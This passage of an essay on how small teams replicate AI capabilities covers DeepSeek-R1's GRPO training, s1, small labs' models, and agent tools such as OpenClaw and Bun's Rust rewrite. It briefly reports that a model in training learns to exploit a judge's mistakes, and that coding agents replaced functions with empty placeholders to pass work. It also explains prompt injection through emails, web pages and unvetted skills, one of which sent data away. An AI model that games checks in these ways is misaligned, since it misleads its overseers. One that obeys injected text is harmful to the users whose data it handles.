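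Narrow imitation is an important exception. With 6,000 examples, the larger LLaMA gained 7 of the 11 points that had separated it from ChatGPT. A small team can therefore get much closer to ChatGPT on a single skill than in general ability.

The study also has limits, most of which Gudibande and colleagues mention. They trained no model larger than 13 billion weights, collected their data in simple ways and only taught the models to copy finished answers. They thought reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own attempts, might do better. Less than two years later, other teams had stronger base models and a published method for reinforcement learning.

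### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it gets more problems right when it has more time to reason. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't publish the method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model with similar scores, and a paper describing how it made the model. Because the weights were public from the start, the replication lag and the open-weight lag were both about four months.

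Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first made an experimental version called R1-Zero. They used no human examples of good reasoning. The training repeats five steps:

1. Pick a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with test cases.
2. Have the current model write several complete answers. DeepSeek used 16.
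3. Score every answer by a fixed rule. An answer earns points if the final result is correct, and also if the reasoning is inside the required markers.
4. Compare each score with the rest of the group.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the answers that did better than average and less likely to write the others.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

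where r is the score of one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Counting only correctness, the scores are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

If only one of the eight answers had been right, it would have received +2.65. If six had been right, each would have received +0.58, and the two wrong answers −1.73 each. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect on the model than a common one. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, their correctness scores are identical, and the model learns nothing from them.

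Step 5 needs some restraint, because a model that changes too much after a few lucky answers can lose its other abilities. For each answer, the program calculates ρ, the probability of that answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. It then maximises the group average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − β × drift.

"Clip" keeps ρ within a set range around 1, which removes the incentive to make a good answer much more likely in a single update. "Drift" measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty.

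DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The usual alternative trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves much memory and computation. Guo and colleagues also avoided using a model to judge R1-Zero's reasoning, because they found that a model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

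R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

But it was unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For the finished R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, fine-tuned on all 800,000 or so, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. It also fine-tuned smaller models on the same examples and released those too. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in 2025. Guo and colleagues admit limits, including little improvement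 so far on some software engineering tasks, according to the journal's press release on Nature Asia.

DeepSeek had far more resources than a small team. The paper lists well over 100 contributors, and they started from the company's own model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. But a small team that read the paper could try the same five-step procedure on a smaller model and an easier task.

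### TinyZero, Sky-T1 and s1

Within days of R1-Zero's publication, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley applied its method to models of up to 3 billion weights. Their project, TinyZero, trained the models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to try combinations and check them, and the team estimated that the computing cost less than $30. Countdown suits the method well because a program can mark any answer instantly. TinyZero showed that the published method worked outside DeepSeek, but the resulting models were good at a narrow task.

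Like the Alpaca group, two other teams used distillation, but they trained their models on long chains of reasoning instead of short answers. One team, also from Berkeley, trained Sky-T1 on 17,000 examples generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model in the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team put the training cost at $450. The other team trained s1 on only 1,000 examples.

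In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's behaviour. Their ten-person team, mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, began by collecting 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were mathematics problems. The team also wrote up 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral examinations in statistics. They had Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google model that shows its reasoning, write a solution to each question.

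They then threw most of the questions away. Removing failed requests and badly formatted text left 51,581. To find the hard ones, they had two Qwen models attempt every question and dropped any that either could solve, which left 24,496. Finally, they sorted the questions into subjects, such as geometry and combinatorics, and drew from 50 subjects in turn, favoring long solutions, until they had 1,000.

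The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on this set. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, roughly the rate Karpathy paid for nanochat's first run, that would cost about $20.

The s1 team also found a way to control how long the model reasons, which they call budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To shorten the reasoning, the team's program inserts the marker early. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. In one example, s1 had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the word and counted three.

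The table compares the results with those of other models, as Muennighoff and colleagues report them. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field score about 70%.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none reported | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
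| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | over 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-preview | not published | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | not published | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The headline claim for s1 was that it beat o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. That is the relative difference on AIME, and the absolute difference is 12 percentage points. AIME has only 30 problems. Fine-tuning raised the number of right answers from 8 to 15, and budget forcing raised it to 17. The gain from fine-tuning is large enough to take seriously, but budget forcing added only two right answers and hardly changed the scores on the other tests.

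On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, s1 scored nearly 14 points below o1-preview, and Sky-T1 scored lower still. These questions need knowledge as well as careful reasoning, and neither team had added much knowledge to the model it started from. On AIME, neither model came close to o1 or R1. The teams had roughly matched o1-preview at one valuable skill, working step by step through problems with short, checkable answers.

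Like Alpaca's $600, the $20 excludes what other companies spent on the original models, here Qwen2.5 and Gemini. It also excludes salaries, failed experiments, and the cost of having Gemini write 59,000 solutions and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the Qwen models' attempts and sort the questions.

The team's choice of questions was itself valuable know-how. When they picked 1,000 questions at random from the cleaned pool, the model scored 36.7% on AIME instead of 50%. When they picked for variety alone, it scored 26.7%, no better than the original Qwen model. When they trained on all 59,000, it scored 53.3%, solving only one more problem than with the chosen 1,000, but training took 394 chip-hours instead of seven. Once the team published its questions, solutions and code, nobody else had to repeat this work.

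Teams soon stopped needing a closed model as the teacher, too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes s1.1, a successor for which the s1 team replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. R1's weights are public, so no company can cut off a team that uses its own copy as the teacher. R1 also seems to have been the better teacher. The s1 team counted 63.0% of the solutions in the new set as correct, compared with 53.6% in the original, and describes s1.1 as the stronger model.

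### Whether this training adds ability

Nearly half of the solutions in s1's training data were therefore wrong, yet the model still improved a great deal. This is hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches a model new mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens in Qwen2.5's original training already included plenty of reasoning, and that their 1,000 examples "just" activated an existing ability. The small difference in results between training on 1,000 and 59,000 examples fits this explanation.

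DeepSeek's researchers take a similar view of their own, much larger effort. They write that models have substantial potential after their original training, which can be unlocked with hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing. DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though the company says it didn't add these on purpose. As a result, the model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

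The arithmetic of GRPO also shows why a model needs some initial ability. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is (1 − p)^16. This is 19% when p is 0.1, 85% when p is 0.01 and 98% when p is 0.001. A group of wrong answers gives the model nothing to learn from, so the method works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally. Practice on these may raise p for harder problems, so the method can still take a model beyond its initial ability.

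Muennighoff and colleagues tried to test this directly by having the base model, Qwen2.5, answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. It still didn't catch up with s1. But this isn't a very good test of hidden ability, because if a model finds the right answer in only 5 of 64 attempts, a wrong answer will usually be more common.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, used a more generous rule, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more. This suggests the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. The rule may overstate the base models' ability, since a model can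 reach a short numerical answer by faulty reasoning or luck. And a user who can't tell which of a hundred answers is correct mostly needs the model to be reliable.

The same researchers found that distillation from a stronger model could extend the range of problems a model solves. The scores in the table are consistent with this. DeepSeek's distilled model, which is the same size as s1 but was trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 16 points higher on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever achieve as much. A small set of examples probably brings out existing ability and a very large one adds to it, but the large set came from a company that had just trained R1.

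Longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing knowledge either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in experiments that ran until March 2026. The researchers varied reasoning effort or length where the models' developers offered a setting for it, and with open-weight models they used s1's trick of adding "Wait", up to 12 times. The extra reasoning was not yet an effective way to improve answers that depend on knowing facts. In s1, the gains from budget forcing had also levelled off after six additions, and the model could fall into repeating itself.

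A small team's result therefore depends heavily on which weights it can download. Teams in 2026 can start from much better models than Qwen2.5, such as GLM-5.2, although fine-tuning the largest of them takes more hardware than the s1 team used.

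## Small laboratories that train their own large models

A team that can train a large model from random weights, instead of fine-tuning someone else's, would keep that ability even if every large developer stopped publishing. In 2022, Cottier doubted that any small group had done this at GPT-3's scale without a larger partner. Since late 2025, two projects with fewer than 70 named contributors each have passed that scale, and one reported a computing bill of under $3 million. Both relied heavily on work that others had published or sold to them, and neither came near the frontier.

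### Four models from 2025 and 2026

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that worked with researchers from several universities. Ai2 published the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions along with the weights. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest model from Arcee AI, a start-up. Two other companies helped Arcee, with Prime Intellect running the chips and DatologyAI preparing the text. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's own model, released shortly before Arcee's.

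Less is public about Inkling, the first model from Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives a release date of 15 July 2026. Willison, in *Inkling* (2026), notes that the card is much shorter than he has come to expect from American laboratories. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* covers the company's general practices, not any single model. Some details, including the type of chip and what the model borrowed from DeepSeek's design, come only from a newsletter by weijinresearch, *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*.

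Olmo 3 uses all its weights for every token. The other three are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for any one token, so training it takes much less computation than training a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

The operations row in the table uses the formula 6 × N × D, where N includes only the weights a model uses for each token. A dash means the figure is missing.

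| | Olmo 3 32B | Trinity Large | INTELLECT-3 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ai2 | Arcee AI | Prime Intellect | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air-Base | No earlier model declared |
| Weights (used per token) | 32 billion (all) | 400 billion (13 billion) | 106 billion (12 billion) | 975 billion (41 billion) |
| Tokens in main training | 5.5 trillion | 17 trillion | — | 45 trillion |
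| Operations in main training | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | — | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| People named | 67 | 66, of whom 29 at Arcee | 22 | — |
| Chips | Up to 1,024 H100 | 2,048 B300 | 512 H200 | GB300, number unknown |
| Time | 56 days | — | Two months, with experiments | — |
| Stated computing cost | $2.75 million | — | — | — |
| Borrowed | Tokeniser derived from OpenAI's | Expert design from DeepSeek; examples from unnamed stronger models | Base model; examples from DeepSeek-R1 | Design from DeepSeek-V3; examples from Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models |
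| Level, by the developer's own tests | Close to Qwen 3 32B | Base model close to GLM-4.5's | Above GLM-4.5-Air, mostly below GLM-4.6 | Coding similar to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 by adapting a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This still took two months on 512 chips, which would cost about $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, more than half of what it cost Ai2 to train a smaller model from scratch. INTELLECT-3 scored six percentage points higher than Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model on the 2024 AIME and eight points higher on a programming test, but only one point higher on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

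Ai2's costs are the best documented. Ettinger and colleagues point out that developers often quote a single dollar figure, such as the $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, and they report elapsed time as well. The main training took about 47 days, including recovery from crashes, and the later stages took about nine. Their cost estimate is

1,024 chips × 56 days × 24 hours × $2 = $2.75 million.

Another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips produced the improved version 3.1. That computing time was worth about $230,000 at the same price. These sums leave out salaries and the research behind the training recipe, which the team developed on models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

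Olmo 3.1 does well at mathematics and less well at questions that need knowledge. It scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size. On GPQA it scored 57.5%, compared with Qwen's 67.3%. Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as much text as Qwen. The first public version of Trinity Large scored only 24.4% on the same AIME. Arcee had spent most of its chip time on the main training run and describes this version as preliminary.

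The developers compared their models with other open-weight models, so their scores don't measure how far they lag behind the best closed ones. Training compute gives a rough idea of the gap. Olmo 3 and Trinity Large each used three to four times as many training operations as GPT-3, but only a fifteenth to a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Inkling used about half the GPT-4 estimate.

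A developer that trains from random weights can still depend on other models. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) answers "N/A" to a question about model dependencies in its public summary of training content, but its first round of fine-tuning used examples generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If large developers stopped releasing weights, Thinking Machines could still train a model, but it would need another source of fine-tuning examples.

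### How Arcee rescued a failing run

Arcee's engineers had read the relevant papers, and their first attempts to train Trinity Large still failed. Training looked healthy at first. Then the router began to send more and more tokens to a few experts, while others fell out of use. The team tracked this with a published measure:

MaxVio = (busiest expert's load − average load) / average load.

If the average expert receives 1,000 tokens and the busiest receives 3,000, MaxVio is 2. In the failed runs, MaxVio stayed steady for a while and then climbed suddenly, and the model largely stopped improving.

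The team lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and made two other targeted changes. Each helped for a while before the problem returned. With little time left, they made six changes at once, including a new way to balance the load. The standard method gives each expert a bias, a number that makes the router more or less likely to choose it. The program raises the bias by a fixed step if the expert has too few tokens and lowers it by the same step if it has too many, so the bias can never settle exactly. Arcee's method multiplies the step by

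tanh(2v), where v = (average load − expert's load) / average load.

An expert with twice the average load gets 96% of a full step down, while one with a load 5% above average gets only 10%. The method also averages each correction with earlier ones. The team had tested the method only briefly, at very small scale. The other changes included more precise arithmetic and three more ordinary layers near the start of the model.

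The run then stayed stable, but because Sirovatka and colleagues made all six changes at once, they don't know which of them solved the problem. Another team can copy all six, but it won't know which to keep if its own model has a different design. One of the changes was a stabilising penalty, whose strength a bug had initially set to zero. When the team introduced the penalty in the middle of training, it had to use a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values disrupted training.

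Teams publish some of this experience. Senghaas and colleagues found that the program that generates a model's answers and the program that trains it can assign very different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. This mismatch could crash a run after several days. Anyone can now use their published fix, which ignores tokens whose two probabilities differ too much.

Extra computing power can also make up for missing knowledge. Ai2 didn't know the best learning rate for fine-tuning its large model, so it tried four in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. An experienced researcher might have guessed it the first time. At $2 per chip-hour, the search cost about $74,000, which is affordable for Ai2 but not for five people with a small grant.

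All four teams finished their models. A start-up that runs out of money after repeated failed training runs has little reason to publish a technical report, so these four successes don't show how often small teams fail.

### Hiring experience and buying it

Arcee got some of its experience through its partners. The Trinity report names seven people from Prime Intellect, all of whom also co-wrote the INTELLECT-3 report. Arcee also used Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning software. DatologyAI supplied 30 of the named contributors and more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly web pages it had rephrased in other formats and styles. So Arcee's 29 people didn't need to know how to do everything themselves. A company that works for many customers can spread know-how among them without anyone changing jobs.

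Much of Thinking Machines' experience came from people it hired from OpenAI, but it also took a good deal from public sources, including DeepSeek's design and Kimi's outputs. It may have used Kimi's outputs mainly for convenience. weijinresearch reports that the first round of fine-tuning, which used these outputs, took little computing power. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, most of the computing after the main training went into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts at tasks.

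Trade-secret law might explain some of the borrowing. Employees can generally take their skills to a new job, but not their old employer's confidential code or documents, so a published design is safer to use than one remembered from a previous job. We can't tell from the finished model how much its makers drew on what they learned at OpenAI.

Thinking Machines had money and experienced staff, but its first model, Inkling, did not reach the frontier. At Ai2's cost per operation, Inkling's main training run would have cost roughly $20 million, although the two organisations' chips and designs differ too much for a precise estimate. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Inkling matched an open-weight model from Nvidia at coding in the company's own tests. Falling short of the frontier may have been partly a choice. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that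 the company was concentrating on models its customers could customise instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Departing co-founders have also taken some of the company's experience with them.

### The "secret sauce" study

Individual cases can't separate the effect of skill from that of money. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate them using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. If one developer consistently gets better models than another with the same amount of compute at about the same time, it presumably has something the other lacks.

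The study measures performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fits the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

Here y is a model's score after a correction for lucky guesses. The period term covers progress that all developers share, and the developer term is the "secret sauce". An effect of size e on the left side is worth as much as multiplying compute by

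10^(e / 0.79).

The effect for the latest period is 0.69, which means that a developer in late 2024 or early 2025 needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than one at the start of the data. Compute is about 60 times as productive at Microsoft (developer effect 1.41) as at the small developers in the data, but only 2.3 times as productive at DeepSeek (0.28).

Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance and the developer about 14%. Compute, time period and developer together leave nearly half of the variation unexplained. Even within one company, compute efficiency was 41 times higher for models near the top of the range than for models near the bottom.

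At the frontier, compute matters far more. The top score in the data rose from 30%, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. That is a gain of 2.5 on the left side of the equation. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the developer +0.3, while GPT-4.5's unusually low compute efficiency subtracted 1.3. Below the frontier, methods count for more. The compute a major developer needed to score at least 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developers' own advantages contributing about equally.

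Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer without access to ever more compute is likely to fall behind at the frontier, and that proprietary techniques are mainly useful for making smaller models better. They also think that because some of these gains are proprietary, know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume.

The results are least precise for the laboratories whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.81, equivalent to about ten times the compute, but its standard error is 0.69, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. The study also relies on an outside website's estimates of compute for some closed models, though the overall pattern holds without them. It leaves out reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since.

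The bigger difficulty in measuring tacit knowledge is that the developer term also includes the effects of good datasets and "teacher" models. The study counts only the operations used to train the model itself, so a company that distils its own powerful model into a small one will look very efficient even if its engineers are no more skilled than anyone else's. The 60-fold advantage could come from data, from a teacher model, which a small team can sometimes download, or from skill, which it can't.

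### Whether better methods favour large developers

A published method might also be worth less to a small team than to a large one. Methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this gain was available at every scale.

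The researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and swapped individual improvements for older alternatives. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

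They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the 1.3 × 10^22 operations typical of a notable model in 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, which DeepMind's Chinchilla research had identified, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a compute saving of about 3,360 times. At 10^16 operations, the same methods give a saving of only about 20 times.

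Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new methods have helped large developers much more than small ones. But 10^16 operations is very little, since Karpathy's $73 reproduction of GPT-2's performance used about 4,000 times as many. Olmo 3 used more than the 2023 level to which the study extends its trend. A laboratory with a few million dollars should therefore get most of the benefit of the Transformer. The disadvantage is greatest for students and hobbyists who train very small models, and for anyone who tests new ideas at that scale, because a method that would help a large model may look useless on a small one.

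The result also depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so a small error in the measured trend would change the result considerably. The experiments don't cover better training data or methods introduced after 2023, such as the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favoured large scale and uses an extreme case to illustrate the idea:

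C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose A is 10. A developer with T = 5 reaches a capability of 25, and doubling A changes nothing. A developer with T = 40 reaches 400, and doubling A takes it to 800. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed such methods because compute was growing. If so, the advantage of large developers partly reflects what researchers chose to work on, and a long shortage of chips could lead them to methods that suit smaller runs.

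The small gains at low compute seem to conflict with the 50-fold improvement that Mertens and colleagues found in smaller models. Better data and stronger teacher models could explain much of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues tested neither. If so, small developers benefit from large training runs mainly by using the resulting models, as Arcee, Prime Intellect and Thinking Machines did when they trained on other models' outputs.

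## Agent tools: Open Deep Research and OpenClaw

A small team that can't train a model near the frontier can still write the software that uses one to carry out tasks. A language model only produces text. An agent program, also called a scaffold or harness, turns that text into actions. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line, and the model replies with the name of a tool and what to enter into it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to a record and sends the record back so the model can choose the next step. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or money. On a long task the record can become too long for the model to take in, so the program also has to shorten it or save notes to files.

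Other developers can copy an agent program much faster than they can copy a model, because the program is ordinary code and needs no training run. After watching the product work, they can guess roughly how it is built, write something similar and try it on a rented model the same day.

### A copy in 24 hours

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, an agent in ChatGPT that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes, then writes a report with citations. At first only Pro subscribers could use it, up to 100 times a month. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that it ran on a version of o3, the company's then-unreleased successor to o1.

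Two days later a team at Hugging Face published a free alternative, Open Deep Research. OpenAI had disclosed little about its agent program, according to Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch*, so the team gave itself 24 hours to reproduce the results and publish the code. The main design choice, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*, was to have the model write short pieces of code that can combine several actions, which cut the number of steps by about 30%. Many agent programs instead have the model request each action in a fixed data format, usually one tool at a time.

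OpenAI and Hugging Face both tested their agents on GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's agent answered 67.36% correctly. *Agents Go Deep*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Hugging Face's copy answered 55.15% correctly and notes that Hugging Face did not try to copy the training.

OpenAI's training probably explains much of the 12-point gap. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025) describes new sets of browsing tasks that the company made for reinforcement learning. The model practised searching, clicking, scrolling and combining information from many websites. Hugging Face's agent ran on o1, an older model that had not had this practice. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, OpenAI's deep research team argued that training a model on the whole task works much better than combining models that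 weren't trained for it. The team had a product to promote, but the scores are consistent with its argument.

The scores don't show how much of the gap came from training, because the two agents also differed in their tools and in the model they started from. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and it blocked several websites during its own test. An agent that browses freely might find an answer online instead of working it out.

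The 24 hours also make the copying look easier than it was. Google had launched a product with the same name in December 2024, an open program called gpt-researcher had let models search the web since 2023, and Hugging Face already had its own library for building agents. But the program itself could be very small, since another open version, by David Zhang, has fewer than 500 lines of code (Jannik, 2025, *The Agent Deep Dive*).

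An open version of the training took longer. Ai2, the non-profit behind Olmo 3, released *DR Tulu* (2025), a recipe for training a deep research model end to end, on 18 November 2025. That was 289 days after OpenAI's launch, whereas Hugging Face's program took two days. Hugging Face called its agent entirely open, but the 55% score depended on paid access to one of OpenAI's closed models.

### OpenClaw

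OpenClaw wasn't a copy of a large laboratory's product. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had earlier founded a software company, saved its first code on 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). In *Introducing OpenClaw*, Steinberger calls it a weekend project that started as a relay for WhatsApp messages. Users install the program on their own computers and send it requests through a messaging app. Fortune (2026) reports that it runs continuously and can manage email and control a web browser. The program doesn't come with a model, so users connect it to Claude, one of OpenAI's models or an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's.

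The project drew little attention until late January, when an entrepreneur launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Steinberger had called his assistant Clawd, but changed the name after Anthropic's lawyers objected. When he announced the name OpenClaw on 30 January, he reported over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and 2 million visitors in one week. Neither number is a count of users (a star is a bookmark). By mid-February, about 600 people had contributed code, which is better evidence of serious interest.

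| Date | Event | Days since the first code |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | Cisco publishes a security warning | 64 |
| 30 January | Steinberger reports over 100,000 stars | 66 |
| 14 February | Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI | 81 |
| 15 February | Willison counts 196,000 stars | 82 |
| 2 March | GitHub shows 247,000 stars and 47,700 copies of the code | 97 |
| 11 March | News reports of Chinese restrictions | 106 |
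| 30 August | The project releases version 2.0 | 278 |

The security problems came mostly from the access that made the program useful. An agent that handles someone's email and passwords can do a lot of damage if it makes a mistake or follows the wrong person's instructions. Emails and web pages reach the model as text, just as the owner's requests do, so a stranger can hide instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. Users could also install "skills", instructions written by other people for particular jobs, which the project didn't check properly. Cisco's researchers tested one and found that it sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. Separately, Moltbook had an exposed database that let anyone take over any agent on the site.

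With OpenClaw, know-how spread from one engineer to the large companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it. OpenAI hired Steinberger, who said a non-profit foundation would look after the program.

In March, the Chinese government moved to restrict use of the program in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of leaked and deleted data. News of the restrictions came 40 days after Steinberger reported 100,000 stars, which is fast for a government. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built on OpenClaw, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services that used it.

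The restrictions applied to organisations that the state already controlled. They did not affect the tens of thousands of copies on GitHub, which anyone may legally use and alter. The warnings also did not quickly make the program safe. Version 2.0 still stored passwords unencrypted and, by default, left off the sandbox that limits what an agent can reach on the computer.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

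Agent programs could also affect how the rest of AI know-how spreads, because a small team may no longer need to hire experienced engineers if an agent can do their work. Jarred Sumner's account of moving a large program from one programming language to another is good evidence that this is starting to happen.

Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory management mistakes had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun into Rust. He did it with AI agents in 11 days in May 2026.

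He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, Anthropic's model, and had agents plan how the new code would handle memory. Then he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through in batches. They then repaired the program until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks.

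Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on they overwrote each other's work. Later they replaced some functions with empty placeholders instead of fixing them, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long explanation. The finished translation fixed 128 old faults and introduced 19 known new ones, which the team later fixed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run on the new version since June.

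At Anthropic's public prices the work would have cost about $165,000, or $55,000 for each year of engineering it replaced, if Sumner's estimate is right. Human engineers might have taken even longer than he thought, since a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter.

The agents clearly replaced a great deal of skilled labour, but they may not have replaced expertise. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, starting by translating part of another program line by line without AI. He knew which errors to look for and had a thorough set of tests that worked in either language. A team without that experience could have bought the same agents and got a worse result.

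Sumner also had advantages that ordinary customers lacked. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company hadn't yet released. Willison remarks that free tokens are a perk of working at Anthropic.

### Two rejected papers

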